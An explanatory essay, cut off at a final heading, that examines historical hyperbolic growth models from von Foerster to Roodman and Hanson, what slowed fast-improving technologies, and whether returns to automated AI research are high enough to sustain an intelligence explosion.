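The exact day was a joke. The population biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. *Science* published the date with a margin of five and a half years either way. The formula fails even with that margin, because moving infinity to 2032, the latest year it allows, still puts today's population above 30 billion.

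Biologists usually expect crowding to slow population growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that a larger human population may instead be better at keeping its members alive, because people communicate and cooperate. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population, which gave a growth exponent of about 2.

Such a curve had to fail at some point. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that by the end of 2025, the population would be doubling every six months on this curve, which is less time than a pregnancy takes. Actual population growth departed from the curve decades before it would have reached this biological limit. The table compares the formula with population figures from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993).

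| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula's yearly growth over the next decade | Actual yearly growth over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.43 | 2.52 | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | 2.4% | 1.8% |

For decades, the world had more people than the formula predicted. According to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), the population growth rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved. But population was so far ahead of the formula by 1968 that it did not fall behind until the 1990s, so anyone checking only the number of people would have noticed the slowdown about 25 years late. In 1987, nineteen years after the growth rate peaked, Stuart Umpleby published a piece in *Science* called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*.

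### More people, more ideas, more food

Kremer supplied the economic mechanism that the 1960 paper lacked. In his model, people live off a fixed amount of land. If A is the level of technology and N is the population, total output is AN<sup>α</sup>, where α is below 1 because each additional worker adds less than the last. Whenever income per person rises above subsistence, population grows until income falls back to that level, so better technology eventually leads to a larger population rather than higher incomes. If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports 3% more people.

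The other half of the loop runs from people to technology. Kremer assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. An invention costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so a larger population improves everyone's technology faster. If each person adds g to technology's growth rate, that rate is gN, and combining the two halves gives

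dN/dt = gN<sup>2</sup>/(1 − α)

This is the same growth exponent of 2 that von Foerster's group had found by fitting a curve.

Kremer tested the equation on population estimates going back to one million BC, when perhaps 125,000 early humans were multiplying at 0.0003% a year. Each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth about half a percentage point higher. This correlation doesn't prove that larger populations caused the acceleration, since technology might have sped up by itself. So Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another, and found that those with larger initial populations had faster technological change.

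The loop could continue even if ideas got harder to find, as long as better technology kept producing more inventors. Kremer considered a version in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. Population growth then rises roughly with N<sup>2/3</sup>, so the population still reaches infinity in finite time.

### Why the loop broke

The simple model assumes that population adjusts at once to better technology, but there is a limit to how fast people can have children. As technological progress sped up, population growth fell behind, and income per person rose permanently above subsistence. Extra income had meant more surviving children when people were poor, but at higher incomes it led to fewer births, because time spent on children costs more in lost wages and parents invest more in each child's education. Demographers call the shift to low death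 and birth rates the demographic transition.

In Kremer's fuller model, the acceleration itself causes this turn. Technology eventually improves faster than any population can grow, so incomes must rise until they reach the level at which population growth slows. The loop therefore breaks without famine or environmental collapse, even if population is far from any physical limit.

Von Foerster and his colleagues proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold families at just over two children, and mentioned heavy taxes on larger families as one way to do it. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, takes this as evidence that they never believed in the doomsday. Cohen's criticism, which Gibbs reports, is that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The two views are compatible, because in the 1960 paper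 von Foerster and his colleagues recognized that lower birth rates could change the trend but expected lowering them to be extraordinarily difficult.

### Infinity in 2047

Slower population growth did not slow the world economy as much, because output per person kept rising. Roodman, an economist then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, therefore studied total world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In his model, the growth rate can depend on the level of output, and random shocks such as a plague or a burst of invention can affect all later output.

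Roodman ran the fitted model 10,000 times from the Stone Age. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories, which is a good fit. When he ran the model forward from 2019, the median date of infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance of never reaching infinity was 1 in 10<sup>69</sup>. A newer version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026), keeps the median at 2047.

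Those odds hold only if the model is right, and Roodman found signs that it is not. When he fitted it to earlier data alone, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was surprisingly high compared with the model's predictions. The four figures since 1990 were low, because growth had been slower and steadier than predicted. The gap is probably wide by now, since Roodman's smooth curve to 2047 implies growth of more than 8% a year in 2026, while world output grew by less than 4% a year as it doubled between 2000 and 2019.

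Roodman does not expect infinite output. He takes the infinity as a sign that the model omits something that matters more as growth speeds up, such as the time new inventions take to spread. If the old pattern continues, he expects another economic explosion, most plausibly through AI: "It wouldn't reach infinity, but it could be big." He also built a version of the model in which growth uses up natural resources, and in that version the explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes more broadly that the world economy may be unstable and could spike or plunge.

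Other hyperbolas fitted to much the same history reach infinity on different dates. The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette estimated 2052, give or take ten years, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, and they too interpreted the date as a change of regime. The economist Robin Hanson fitted a hyperbola to world output that reached infinity in 2004.

### Jumps between steady rates

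Hanson rejected that hyperbola because its average error was 10%. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), he described history as three periods of exponential growth. Output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and under industry it was approaching a doubling every 6.3 years. This model had an average error of 1.7%, though it used eight adjustable parameters to fit 54 data points.

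On this account, growth accelerates only during transitions between growth modes. Hanson suggests that a faster mode becomes possible once the economy reaches a certain size or density, or some key technology becomes cheap enough. Each mode in his preferred model grew roughly 150 to 240 times faster than the one before. If the next jump were similar, the economy would double about every two weeks.

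A few past jumps are a very weak basis for a forecast. If the industrial mode had lasted as many doublings as the hunting or farming mode, the next mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996. Hanson's fit also had industry halfway to full dominance by 2020, which implies a doubling time of about 12 or 13 years, but the actual doubling up to 2019 took 19 years.

A history of exponential modes doesn't rule out a singularity either. Roodman points out that the mode after next could arrive within days and double output in seconds. If every mode lasted nine doublings and was 150 times faster than the last, the next mode would take 18 weeks, the one after it less than a day, and the whole infinite series little more than 18 weeks. That would meet both of Ord's conditions for infinity in finite time. Hanson thought it unreasonable to expect such an endless series.

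### How good are the ancient numbers?

The choice between a smooth hyperbola and a few jumps depends heavily on population estimates for periods when hardly anyone counted people. Kremer takes most of his estimates from a 1978 book by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and Hanson's output series draws on the same book. McEvedy and Jones defended their early estimates by writing, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Output estimates before 1800 add little independent evidence, because economists largely calculate them by multiplying population by a subsistence income.

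Early population estimates are uncertain enough to change whether population appears to have grown or shrunk. Kremer's table has 170 million people in the year 1 and 265 million in the year 1000, an increase of more than half. Johansen and Sornette put population 2,000 years ago at about 300 million. If we start from their estimate and use Kremer's figure for the year 1000, population would have shrunk over the same thousand years.

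Kremer argues that random errors should hide his result rather than create it. If the population estimate for one date is too low, growth from that date looks too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly, the opposite of what his theory predicts. This is a fair defence against random error, but not against a bias shared by all the early figures.

The researcher Ben Garfinkel doubts that one variable and some noise can describe ten thousand years of economic history. In the discussion of his essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, he finds it more likely that growth in each era was irregular, under a rough upper limit. Roodman replied that the case for a singularity does not depend on Kremer's growth exponent of 2, since Roodman's own estimate of about 1.55 for world output is also above 1. But Roodman accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that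 "the data are so bad" that elaborate statistics may add little to ordinary argument.

Whichever side is right, the demographic transition happened in the period for which population data are good. It supports the limited conclusion that a hyperbola can fit a long stretch of history and still fail when one part of the feedback loop changes. This does not mean that every accelerating process is about to stop, and a good fit to past data does not show which part of the loop will change.

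### Could AI replace the missing link?

The best reply to the population example starts from the same mechanism. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that for most of the last 10,000 years, labour, capital and technology could all accumulate, so more output led to more of each, which led to still more output. The demographic transition took labour out of this loop. AI systems that can do people's work could put labour back, because companies can spend additional output on chips and run more AI workers on them.

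In the growth models Davidson finds most plausible in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, ideas get harder to find, so even steady exponential growth needs an exponentially growing population. These models correctly predict no acceleration since about 1880. They also allow super-exponential growth if more output again produces more workers, so the lack of acceleration since 1880 is compatible with a future AI-driven explosion.

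AI workers could also multiply much faster than people. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in human fertility, but that machines able to substitute for human labour might remove this limit. Copying a trained model takes little time, so the number of AI workers would be limited by how fast companies can build the chips and power supplies to run them.

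This reply is stronger than an appeal to the old curve. It makes the date of 2047 largely irrelevant, because Roodman's fit describes a world in which people did the work. The speed of a loop with AI workers would depend instead on how much research and other work each new chip can do.

The reply requires AI to replace people throughout the loop, because any work left to them would become a bottleneck. The United Nations projects that the human population will peak at 10.3 billion in the 2080s, according to the Austrian newspaper Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026).

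## What slowed other technologies that were improving fast?

Laws of physics rarely stop a fast-improving technology directly. Computer chips came closest to such a limit when their clock speeds stopped rising in the mid-2000s, because faster chips would have overheated. Airliners stopped getting faster because flying faster used too much fuel and made too much noise. Electric motors, the tools of drug discovery and DNA sequencing all kept improving, but the factories and medicines that depended on them improved much later or much less, because a slower step limited their progress. None of these technologies could take over the research that improved it, which is the best reason to expect AI to behave differently.

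### More researchers for every doubling

Moore's law has held since the early 1970s, with one doubling about every two years, but only because companies kept adding researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates the industry's research effort by dividing its research spending by the wages of skilled workers. By this measure, one doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The paper also finds rising effort and falling returns across many industries, products and firms.

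A comment in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that the need for more researchers should surprise nobody. After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as in 1970, so the next doubling will add about 32 million times as many transistors to the same area as the first did. Each researcher now accounts for well over a million times as many added transistors as in 1970, but only about an eighteenth as much percentage growth. Percentage growth is the more useful measure here because an intelligence explosion requires growth rates to rise, and 18 times as many researchers only kept the growth rate of chip density constant.

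Clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes each second, did stall. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 740,000 steps a second in 1971, and its fastest chip of 2004 ran at 3.8 billion, about 5,000 times as many. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors ran at about 6 billion, though at the earlier pace they would have passed 600 billion.

The obstacle was heat. Each time a transistor switches, it uses energy proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it stores at a given voltage) times the square of the voltage. Halving every dimension of a transistor halves its capacitance, and for decades engineers could halve the voltage as well, so each switch took an eighth of the energy. Four times as many transistors then fitted into the same area and each could switch twice as often, so the total heat stayed the same. By the mid-2000s this no longer worked, because transistors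 designed for very low voltages leak current even when they are off. With the voltage fixed, the same shrinkage and speed increase produce four times the heat.

Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip, so total computing power kept rising. Extra processors help only with work that programmers can divide into parts that run at the same time. The work of training an AI model can be divided very well, so the stall in clock speed did little to slow AI.

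### Faster than airlines wanted

The Douglas DC-3, the most successful airliner of the 1930s, cruised at about 180 knots. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at 525. If speed had kept nearly tripling every 22 years, airliners would now fly at about 14,000 knots, close to the speed of a satellite in low orbit.

Commercial airliners have become slightly slower since the 1960s. MIT School of Engineering's 2009 article *Why hasn't commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* gives typical cruising speeds of 480 to 510 knots. In it, Mark Drela, an aeronautics professor at MIT, says the main reason is to save fuel. Newer engines have large front fans that use less fuel because they move more air at a lower speed, but they work best on slower aircraft. Slower aircraft also need less wing sweep, so they can be lighter and cheaper.

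Engineers knew how to make airliners faster, but weak demand and regulation held Concorde back. It carried passengers across the Atlantic at just over twice the speed of sound from 1976 until 2003. Few people could afford the fares, and the aircraft's sonic boom limited where it could fly. The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973, and many other countries had similar bans.

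Regulations can change more easily than physical limits. On 30 June 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration, the American aviation regulator, proposed replacing the ban on supersonic flight over land with a noise standard for new aircraft (Maharishi 2026, *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*; Revell 2026, *'Lightning speed'*). The government wants a new noise threshold by mid-2027 (King 2026, *Trump Administration Wants New Noise Threshold For Supersonic Planes By Mid-2027*). Even if the rule takes effect, supersonic aircraft will still burn more fuel per passenger than subsonic ones.

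The flat speed record is therefore weak evidence of how good aircraft engineers were after 1958. They kept improving airliners in ways that customers would pay for, mainly fuel economy, which a graph of speed doesn't show.

### Trends that outlast each technique

Solar panels have improved for half a century without levelling off. In 2019 dollars, the price per watt of capacity fell from about $106 in 1976 to about 38 cents in 2019, an average fall of about 12% a year. Prices stopped falling for a few years in the 2000s, when refined silicon was scarce, but they have fallen a good deal further since 2019.

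No single technique could have cut the price of solar panels almost 280-fold. An ordinary silicon cell can turn at most about 29% of the energy in sunlight into electricity, and commercial panels have gone from roughly 10% to well over 20%, so better efficiency explains only a factor of two or three. The rest of the fall came from cheaper silicon, thinner slices of it, larger factories and better ways of making each new cell design. The 29% limit applies only to cells made of silicon alone. Laboratory cells with an added layer of perovskite, a material that makes better use of blue light, have passed 34%.

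A series of S-curves can add up to a steady exponential trend. Suppose each technique improves a product tenfold over ten years, then levels off just as the next one begins. After five techniques, the product is 100,000 times better, although no single technique improved it more than tenfold. For the growth rate to keep rising, the techniques would have to arrive at shorter and shorter intervals, or each would have to bring a larger gain than the last.

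Kurzweil based his forecast on this kind of succession. Solar panels are good evidence that it can go on for a long time, but weaker evidence for acceleration. Cheaper panels attract more buyers, and larger production makes panels cheaper still. Even with this feedback loop operating throughout, the price fell at a fairly steady rate over the long run. A successor also does not always take over. Concorde was the natural successor to the 707, but airlines did not want it. No technique has restored the old growth in clock speed, although many laboratories have looked for one.

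### Factories built around a steam engine

Electricity took about four decades to make American factories much more productive. Edison's first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but by 1900 electric motors drove less than 5% of factory machinery, measured by power. Their share passed half only around 1919 and reached almost 80% by 1929. The standard account of this delay is the economist Paul David's 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*, which Pethokoukis (2023) summarises and quotes in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*.

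Productivity followed the same timetable. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) measures manufacturing output relative to the labour and capital that went into it. That ratio grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, so the cause must have been something that most factories had in common.

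A steam-powered factory had one engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Many owners who bought electric motors kept this layout and used each motor to drive a group of machines. The large gains came when every machine had its own motor. Builders could then leave out the shafts and the heavy walls that supported them. Managers could arrange machines in the order materials passed through the factory, and close one department for changes while the others kept working.

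All this worked best in a new single-storey building, but most owners already had buildings. David attributed much of the delay to the "unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". Architects and engineers also had to work out the new designs for many different industries.

The surge also had causes other than electricity. David and Wright point out that power from the large utilities became much cheaper during the First World War. Mass immigration from Europe also ended, and after 1920 the hourly wage, adjusted for prices, was 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to use labour more efficiently just as the new factory designs let them do it.

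Newer research has found faster gains from electrification than the usual story describes. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) compared industries within American counties and found that electricity quickly raised output per worker and that organisational changes soon followed. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) studied individual manufacturers in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926 and found that those who electrified became more productive than those who did not.

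These findings are compatible with a long national delay if electricity spread slowly between factories but quickly benefited those that adopted it. The delay would then be a poor guide to what one determined company can do. An AI laboratory that reorganises its research around AI doesn't have to wait for thousands of other firms to replace their buildings, though the wider economy might have to.

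### Cheaper tools, dearer drugs

Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs that American regulators approved for each billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell about a hundredfold, halving roughly every nine years. The drug-industry analyst Jack Scannell and three colleagues described the trend in 2012 and called it Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled backwards. Over the same period, chemists and biologists gained far better tools. Machines could test huge numbers of compounds automatically, and DNA sequencing and computer modelling became orders of magnitude cheaper.

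Part of the decline results from earlier success. Scannell explains in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that a good drug becomes cheap once its patent expires, and any new drug for the same disease has to compete with it. Generic drugs made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and make up more than 90% today. Companies therefore move on to diseases that have resisted treatment, such as advanced Alzheimer's.

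For these diseases, researchers often have no laboratory test that reliably predicts whether a compound will help a patient. Scannell argues that a test's accuracy matters more than the number of compounds it can handle. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 compounds would work in patients, and that a test on animals or cells passes all 10 but also wrongly passes 5% of the rest. About 510 compounds go on to human trials, and one in 51 works. If a faster machine screens 100,000 compounds, about 5,100 go on to trials, and still one in 51 works. If scientists instead cut the error rate from 5% to 0.5%, only about 60 of the original 10,000 go on to trials, and one in six works.

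Faster machines speed up the cheap part of drug development but leave the expensive part, trials in people, as wasteful as before. In 2018, companies had about 1,500 cancer compounds in human trials, chosen using animal and cell tests that, according to Scannell, nearly everyone involved considered inadequate.

The trend has improved somewhat since 2010. Annual approvals, which had long been between 20 and 30, have roughly doubled, but many of the new drugs are for rare diseases, so each has fewer potential patients. Approvals per dollar are a crude measure, since they count a minor variant the same as a vaccine that ends a pandemic. Regulators also require much more evidence than they did in the 1950s. These two things could explain some of a hundredfold fall, but hardly all of it.

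DNA sequencing is the most extreme case of a fast tool inside a slow process. Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked sequencing costs at the laboratories it funds. Sequencing one human genome cost about $95 million in September 2001, according to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which republishes the figures. By 2022 the cost had fallen to about $500, halving about every 14 months. If it had halved every two years, as in Moore's law, it would still have been about $66,000.

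Much of the gain in DNA sequencing came from a change of technique. The older method read relatively few DNA fragments at a time, while the machines that replaced it around 2008 read millions at once. DataHub estimates that the change brought a decade's worth of savings in a single year.

Medicine has improved far more slowly than this. Scannell finds that genetics has helped most with rare diseases that have a simple genetic cause, where researchers can match a drug to a fault and find the patients who have it. It has helped much less with common diseases, in which single genes usually matter less. Even when the cause is simple, a treatment can take a long time to develop. Biochemists identified the fault behind sickle-cell disease in the 1950s, but regulators did not approve a gene-editing treatment for it until 2023. For most of that time, doctors needed a safe way to correct the fault,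 and then years of trials to show that it worked, rather than cheaper sequencing.

### The arithmetic of the slowest step

The general rule comes from computing. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that the part of a program that can't be split among processors limits how much adding processors can speed it up. Suppose a job takes 100 days and a new tool does 90 days of that work instantly. The job still takes 10 days, so it is ten times as fast, and no further improvement to the tool can make it faster.

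If a fraction f of the original time becomes s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

1/((1 − f) + f/s)

The table gives the result for a few cases.

| Share of the original time that the tool speeds up | Tool 10 times as fast | Tool 100 times as fast | Tool instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

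If a tool speeds up 90% of the work, most of the benefit comes from the early improvements to the tool. Raising the tool's speedup from 10 times to 100 times less than doubles the overall speed. Making it instantaneous after that adds less than another 10%.

The limit on the overall speed-up depends on the share of time the improved step takes, so an impressive tool can have a small effect. If chemists need four years to find a drug and doctors need eight to test it, instant discovery cuts the total from twelve years to eight, which makes the whole process 1.5 times as fast. Concorde halved the flight time but didn't shorten the journey to the airport.

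The rule assumes that the slow steps stay as they are, but people can shorten them or redesign the process to avoid them. Shortening the slow steps makes a bigger difference once the fast steps take no time. When the job took 100 days, saving five days would have sped it up by about 5%. Once it takes only 10 days, saving the same five days doubles its speed. Factory owners eventually redesigned their process to avoid slow steps when they removed the shafts.

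Even if research could run at most ten times as fast as its old pace, five years at that speed would produce as much progress as fifty years did before.

### What changes if the technology does the research?

Progress in all these technologies needed human researchers, since airliners do not design airliners and sequencing machines do not plan clinical trials. Better AI, however, could do some of the research needed to improve AI further.

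The chip record suggests how large the difference could be. The number of researchers rose 18-fold over 25 doublings of chip density, so the industry needed about 12% more researchers for each doubling to keep to its schedule. If each doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, the next would have needed 12% more work but had twice the staff, so it would have taken 56% as long. Starting from a two-year doubling, infinitely many doublings would have taken about four and a half years in total.

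Factories take too long to build for this to have happened, but the calculation shows that a feedback loop need not stop just because each improvement takes more research than the last. Bloom and colleagues found that ideas about chips have become much harder to find, and their result is often cited as evidence against an intelligence explosion. But chips improved faster than ideas became harder to find, which would have been enough for the loop to speed up if chips had been able to do the research. Whether AI research yields as much improvement for the same effort has to be measured separately.

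Engineers have left much of the detailed layout of chips to software for decades, and nobody could draw a chip with billions of transistors by hand. Even so, the doublings did not come faster, and the number of researchers kept rising. The slowest steps probably limited progress. Software took over some of the design work, but people still had to do the rest, and factories still took years to build.

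The same thing could happen to AI if it takes over only part of AI research. Writing code is like screening compounds. An AI system can do an enormous amount of it quickly, but the results still need testing. Those tests are much faster than drug trials, since training a small model takes hours or days and a large one months, but they can be unreliable in a similar way. If methods that work on small models or raise benchmark scores often fail when large models do real work, a laboratory with a million AI researchers will mostly produce more false leads for its few large training runs.

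AI could be different because of its general ability. Electric motors could not redesign factories, and sequencing machines could not run better trials. An AI system that could do any kind of research could work on whichever step was slowest, including the design of better tests. It would still have to wait for experiments to finish and for factories to produce chips, though it might find ways to need fewer experiments or chips.

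The fastest stories require AI to speed up nearly every part of research. In the forecast behind *AI 2027*, research reaches 25 times the pace that humans alone could manage. This is possible only if the steps that AI does not speed up made up at most 4% of the original time. At the 2,500-fold pace near the end of the story, the limit is 0.04%, or about one minute of a 40-hour week.

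## Does AI research yield enough to keep speeding itself up?

If AI systems do the research on AI software and compute stays fixed, progress keeps speeding up only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency. The returns to research, r, are the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort, so progress speeds up when r is above 1. The best-known estimate for fixed compute, from March 2025, puts r between about 0.5 and 2, so r could be above or below 1. Several writers concluded in 2026 that this feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself, but they relied mainly on a calculation for a loop in which people still do much of the research.

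### Why r has to exceed 1

The condition comes from Jones's equation for technological progress:

dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is research labour, λ accounts for duplicated effort, and β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises total research output by only 52%. If β is 0.5, each time A doubles, its percentage growth rate falls by 29% if research labour stays the same.

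Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δL<sup>λ</sup>/A<sup>β</sup>. For this rate to stay constant, L<sup>λ</sup> has to grow as fast as A<sup>β</sup>. Each doubling of research effort then pays for λ/β doublings of software efficiency, so

r = λ/β

(When yearly effort grows exponentially, the total effort accumulated so far doubles just as often, so r is the same for both.)

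When AI systems do all the research with fixed compute, the growth exponent p is 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. This is because doubling the software's efficiency doubles the AI workforce, but keeping up the old pace then takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much effort. If r is above 1, that is less than twice as much, so the next doubling comes sooner.

### Two loops with the same start

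Each doubling takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long as the one before. The table compares two loops whose first doubling takes six months with a third that keeps a steady pace.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.6 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research (r) | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Growth exponent (p) | 1.1 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Each doubling compared with the last | 7% shorter | same length | 11% longer |
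| Length of the tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 6 months | 15.3 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 45 months | 60 months | 100 months |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient in every column. The difference between an r of 1.2 and an r of 0.8 would be hard to notice at first, since the second doubling takes 5.6 months at 1.2 and 6.7 months at 0.8.

In the equation, the first loop reaches infinity after 90 months, but this leaves out the generation time, which Ord thinks is very unlikely to fall to zero. An r above 1 means that the loop speeds up, but it doesn't imply that the loop ever reaches infinity.

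*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, estimates that the efficiency of AI software was doubling roughly every six months. The compute needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months, and the price of running one about every four, so they chose a figure in between. They also thought that full automation might immediately cut the doubling time to a month or two, because a company could run so many AI researchers at once.

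That initial jump matters a great deal and is independent of r. A loop with an r of 0.8 whose first doubling takes one month completes ten doublings in 17 months. It stays ahead of the accelerating loop in the table until both have improved about a millionfold. In Forethought's example of a loop that slows down, r is 0.7 and the doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software still becomes 32 times as efficient in ten months.

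*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction with a "reproduction number" like the one in epidemiology. The number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. When it is above 1, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. Raising the basic productivity of research speeds up progress but doesn't change this number. A company can therefore see very fast progress from a feedback loop that is dying out, or pass the threshold of 1 before anyone can see an acceleration.

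### Estimates from the history of software

Researchers can estimate r before AI does any research by comparing how fast software improved with how fast human research effort grew. Most of the estimates that Forethought collected come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The last row is Eth and Davidson's own rough calculation. The right-hand column shows what each estimate would mean for a fully automated loop, with λ kept at 0.6.

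| Field | Estimate of r | Each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 11% longer |
| Linear programming (a standard method for planning and scheduling) | 1.1 | 4% shorter |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 11% shorter |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using training data) | 1.6 | 14% shorter |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 | 26% shorter |
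| Algorithms in general | about 4 | 27% shorter |

Five of the six estimates are above 1, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. The 90% range for image recognition, the most relevant field in the table, runs from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI measured research effort in that field by counting researchers, without accounting for how good they were. Preliminary work at Epoch AI suggested a value at least as high for language models.

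The estimate of r for algorithms in general, 4, is the weakest. The typical algorithm became 28% more efficient each year, and Eth and Davidson divided this by 7%, the approximate yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. But most programmers do not invent algorithms. If the number of people who do grew by 20% a year, r would be below 1.5.

The image-recognition data also don't match the equation, because they track the cost of training a system, while the AI workforce in the equation grows when systems become cheaper to run. Cheaper training can partly make up for this mismatch by letting companies build a more capable system for the same money.

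Eth and Davidson then adjusted the historical figures upwards. Better ways of prompting a model and giving it tools multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r by a factor of up to two. New abilities, which efficiency data do not capture, might raise it by another factor of two. Their best guess for r became 1 to 4. They put r for computer hardware at about 7 in the long run and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI. These figures fit the chip industry's 18-fold rise in research effort over 25 doublings.

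Finally, they lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers had more compute for experiments every year while this progress was happening. If the extra compute caused some of the progress, estimates based on that period overstate what researchers could achieve without it. At the low end of the range, each doubling would take 52% longer than the last, and at the high end, 19% less time.

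The result comes from taking measured values close to 1 and applying two generous upward corrections and one downward correction, and the sizes of all three corrections are guesses. Forethought reasonably concludes that an explosion with fixed hardware is "at least decently likely", but an equally careful person could make slightly different guesses and reach the opposite conclusion.

### How strong is the loop now?

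AI does only part of AI research today, so r alone can't show whether the present loop sustains itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore split the loop into three links and multiplied their strengths. They ask whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which capability would keep growing faster with no further growth in people or compute. (They reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capability that becomes infinite, a much stricter use than the usual one.)

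They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines results from many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. The three links are:

- **From research effort to software:** r, which they set at 1 because software efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year.
- **From software to capability:** about 4.5 ECI points for each doubling of software efficiency.
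- **From capability to research effort:** the percentage that each additional point adds to research effort. They found almost no direct evidence on this.

Working backwards shows how large the unknown link between model gains and research effort must be. Suppose software efficiency doubles and the next model gains 4.5 points. If r is 1, research effort must also double for the next efficiency doubling to take no longer. Each point must therefore add about 15% to research effort.

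One rough comparison uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies found no clear speed-up from AI at the start of that period, but by the spring of 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, so doubling software efficiency would raise research effort by about 48%, not the 100% needed.

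Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The table applies their method to each figure. A strength of 1 means the loop just sustains itself.

| Gain in research productivity over 16 ECI points | Strength of the loop | How many times too weak |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 7 |
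| 2 times | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 12 times | 1 | strong enough |

Even these numbers may overstate how much AI research speeds itself up, because they are based on the assumption that research speeds up by the same factor as an engineer's work. Research also depends on experiments, which still need chips and time.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, is more pessimistic. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he charts the loop's strength using the same model and estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If the other two links stay the same, his estimate corresponds to a gain in research productivity of only about 1.3 to 1.6 times over the 16 points, which overlaps with the lower part of the range in METR's survey. His estimate is a defensible reading of the evidence, though the evidence is weak.

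Naam asks whether even fully autonomous self-improvement would lead to an explosion, but he estimates the strength of the current loop. As AI takes over more of the research, each improvement in AI adds more to total research effort. Once AI does all of it, doubling the software's efficiency doubles research effort even if the software becomes no more intelligent, and an explosion again requires only that r exceed 1. So if the loop has a strength of 0.2 today, full automation may or may not lead to an explosion.

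### Which measurements drive the disagreement

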